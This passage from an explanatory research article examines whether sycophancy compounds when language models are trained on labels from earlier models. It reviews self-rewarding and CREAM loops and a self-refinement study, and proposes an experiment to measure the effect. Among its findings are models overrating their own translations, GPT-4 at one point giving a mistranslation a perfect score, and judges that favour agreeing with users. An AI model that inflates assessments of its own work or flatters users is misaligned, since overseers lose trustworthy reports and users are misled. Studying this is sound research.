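In Yuan and colleagues' loop, responses became 42% longer from the first model to the second and another 64% longer from the second to the third. The faster growth in the second round could reflect compounding, but that round also used more training pairs, 6,942 instead of 3,964. The longer responses may also have been better, since the researchers preferred the later models by a growing margin when they compared responses without knowing which model had written them. They did no safety evaluation and warn that the increase in length needs more study.

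Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, ran a similar loop with smaller models, which were poor at grading with written instructions. They instead scored each response by how much more probable it had become since the start of training:

score = ln(present probability) − ln(starting probability)

Under this rule, changes in the policy's probabilities carry over to the labeler by definition. If earlier rounds have made endorsements of the brain myth more probable and corrections less probable, the labeler gives the endorsements a higher score.

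On five tests of reasoning and knowledge, Llama 3's average accuracy rose from 80.2% to 81.0% after one round of self-training, then fell to 80.7%. Llama 2's fell from 49.4% to 48.0%, then to 40.1%. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the decline comes from bias that accumulates in the model's scores.

The paper's own measurements suggest that noise was also important. When successive versions of Llama 3 ranked the same responses, the second put only 39% of pairs in the same order as the first, which is worse than chance. If one steady bias had been growing, successive judges should have agreed more and more.

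To reduce the problem, Wang and colleagues trained less strongly on labels when successive models disagreed. In effect, this turns hard labels into soft ones, so if two models agree on 73% of pairs, each label counts as a 73% chance that the winner is better. With this method, Llama 3 reached 83.4% after two rounds and Llama 2 reached 50.5%.

This safeguard wouldn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. Two successive models that both favor agreement with the user will choose the same response, so the method would treat their shared bias as a sign of reliability. An outside judge is a better check. When Wang and colleagues used a separate reward model, helped by the correct answers to some questions, Llama 2 rose to 59.4% instead of collapsing.

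In a third experiment, which involved no retraining, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024, *Pride and Prejudice*) had models translate text, then criticize and rewrite their own translation up to ten times. They compared the score each model gave its own translations with an independent score, on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect).

A human rater scored a sample of Yoruba-to-English translations before and after the ten steps. GPT-4 overrated its translations by about 8 points at the start and nearly 15 at the end, and Google's Gemini by about 10 and nearly 18. The translations didn't measurably improve. In one case, GPT-4 mistranslated a sentence about formerly diabetic mice, writing that healthy rats had developed diabetes. After two rewrites, GPT-4 gave the translation a perfect score, though the human score hadn't changed.

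Part of this growth comes from the procedure, because a model kept a rewrite only if it scored it higher than the previous version. Even an unbiased judge that made random errors would tend to keep the versions it overrated. Xu and colleagues found the same effect when models picked the best of many translations. Llama 2 7B overrated a single translation by about 9 points, but overrated the one it scored highest out of 32 by about 21.

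Overrating one's own work differs from agreeing with a user, but the selection effect would also apply to a judge that overrates agreeable responses. Xu and colleagues also found that overrating leveled off in the largest Llama 2 model but kept growing in the smaller ones, and that accurate outside feedback reduced it.

### Tracking sycophancy itself

A search found no experiments that track sycophancy across successive generations of models trained on AI labels, although AI companies may have run such tests privately. The experiment would not be very difficult to design.

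Researchers would first collect human choices on several thousand mixed pairs, then keep these pairs out of training and use them to test every generation. In each round, they would record the labeler's tilt, the preference model's tilt and how often the new policy endorses false beliefs in its own responses. The policy would then become the next labeler, and they would measure its tilt as a judge before it labeled anything.

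These measurements would show which step of the argument fails, if any does. For example, if the policy's endorsement rate rises from 30% to 40% but its tilt as a judge stays at 0.2, the increase in agreeableness hasn't carried over into its grading.

The experiment would need a comparison loop that keeps the original labeler throughout. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether sycophancy grew because the labeler had changed or because the policy had trained longer under the same labeler bias, as in Magistrali and colleagues' second round. Another loop could add human labels to every round, to see how many are needed to stop the growth.

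Estimating g would require at least three generations of labelers. In the simple model, each change in tilt is g times the previous change, and c cancels out. If the tilts are 0.2, 0.44 and 0.608, the changes are 0.24 and 0.168, so g is 0.168 / 0.24 = 0.7.

In practice the changes could be too small to detect. At a g of 1.3, the first round raises endorsement only from 55% to about 56.5%, and distinguishing these rates would take more than 8,000 independent verdicts from each labeler. Recording the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts would reduce this number, as would starting with a more strongly biased labeler.

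Random differences between training runs are also a problem. Kim and Choi found that the changes common to all their runs varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the trait they wanted to measure. They solved this by training two copies of the student from the same starting weights and prompts, each with a different judge, and comparing the results. A sycophancy study could start one loop with a labeler that favors agreement and the other with a neutral one. If the gap between the loops widened with each generation, the labeler's initial bias would be compounding.
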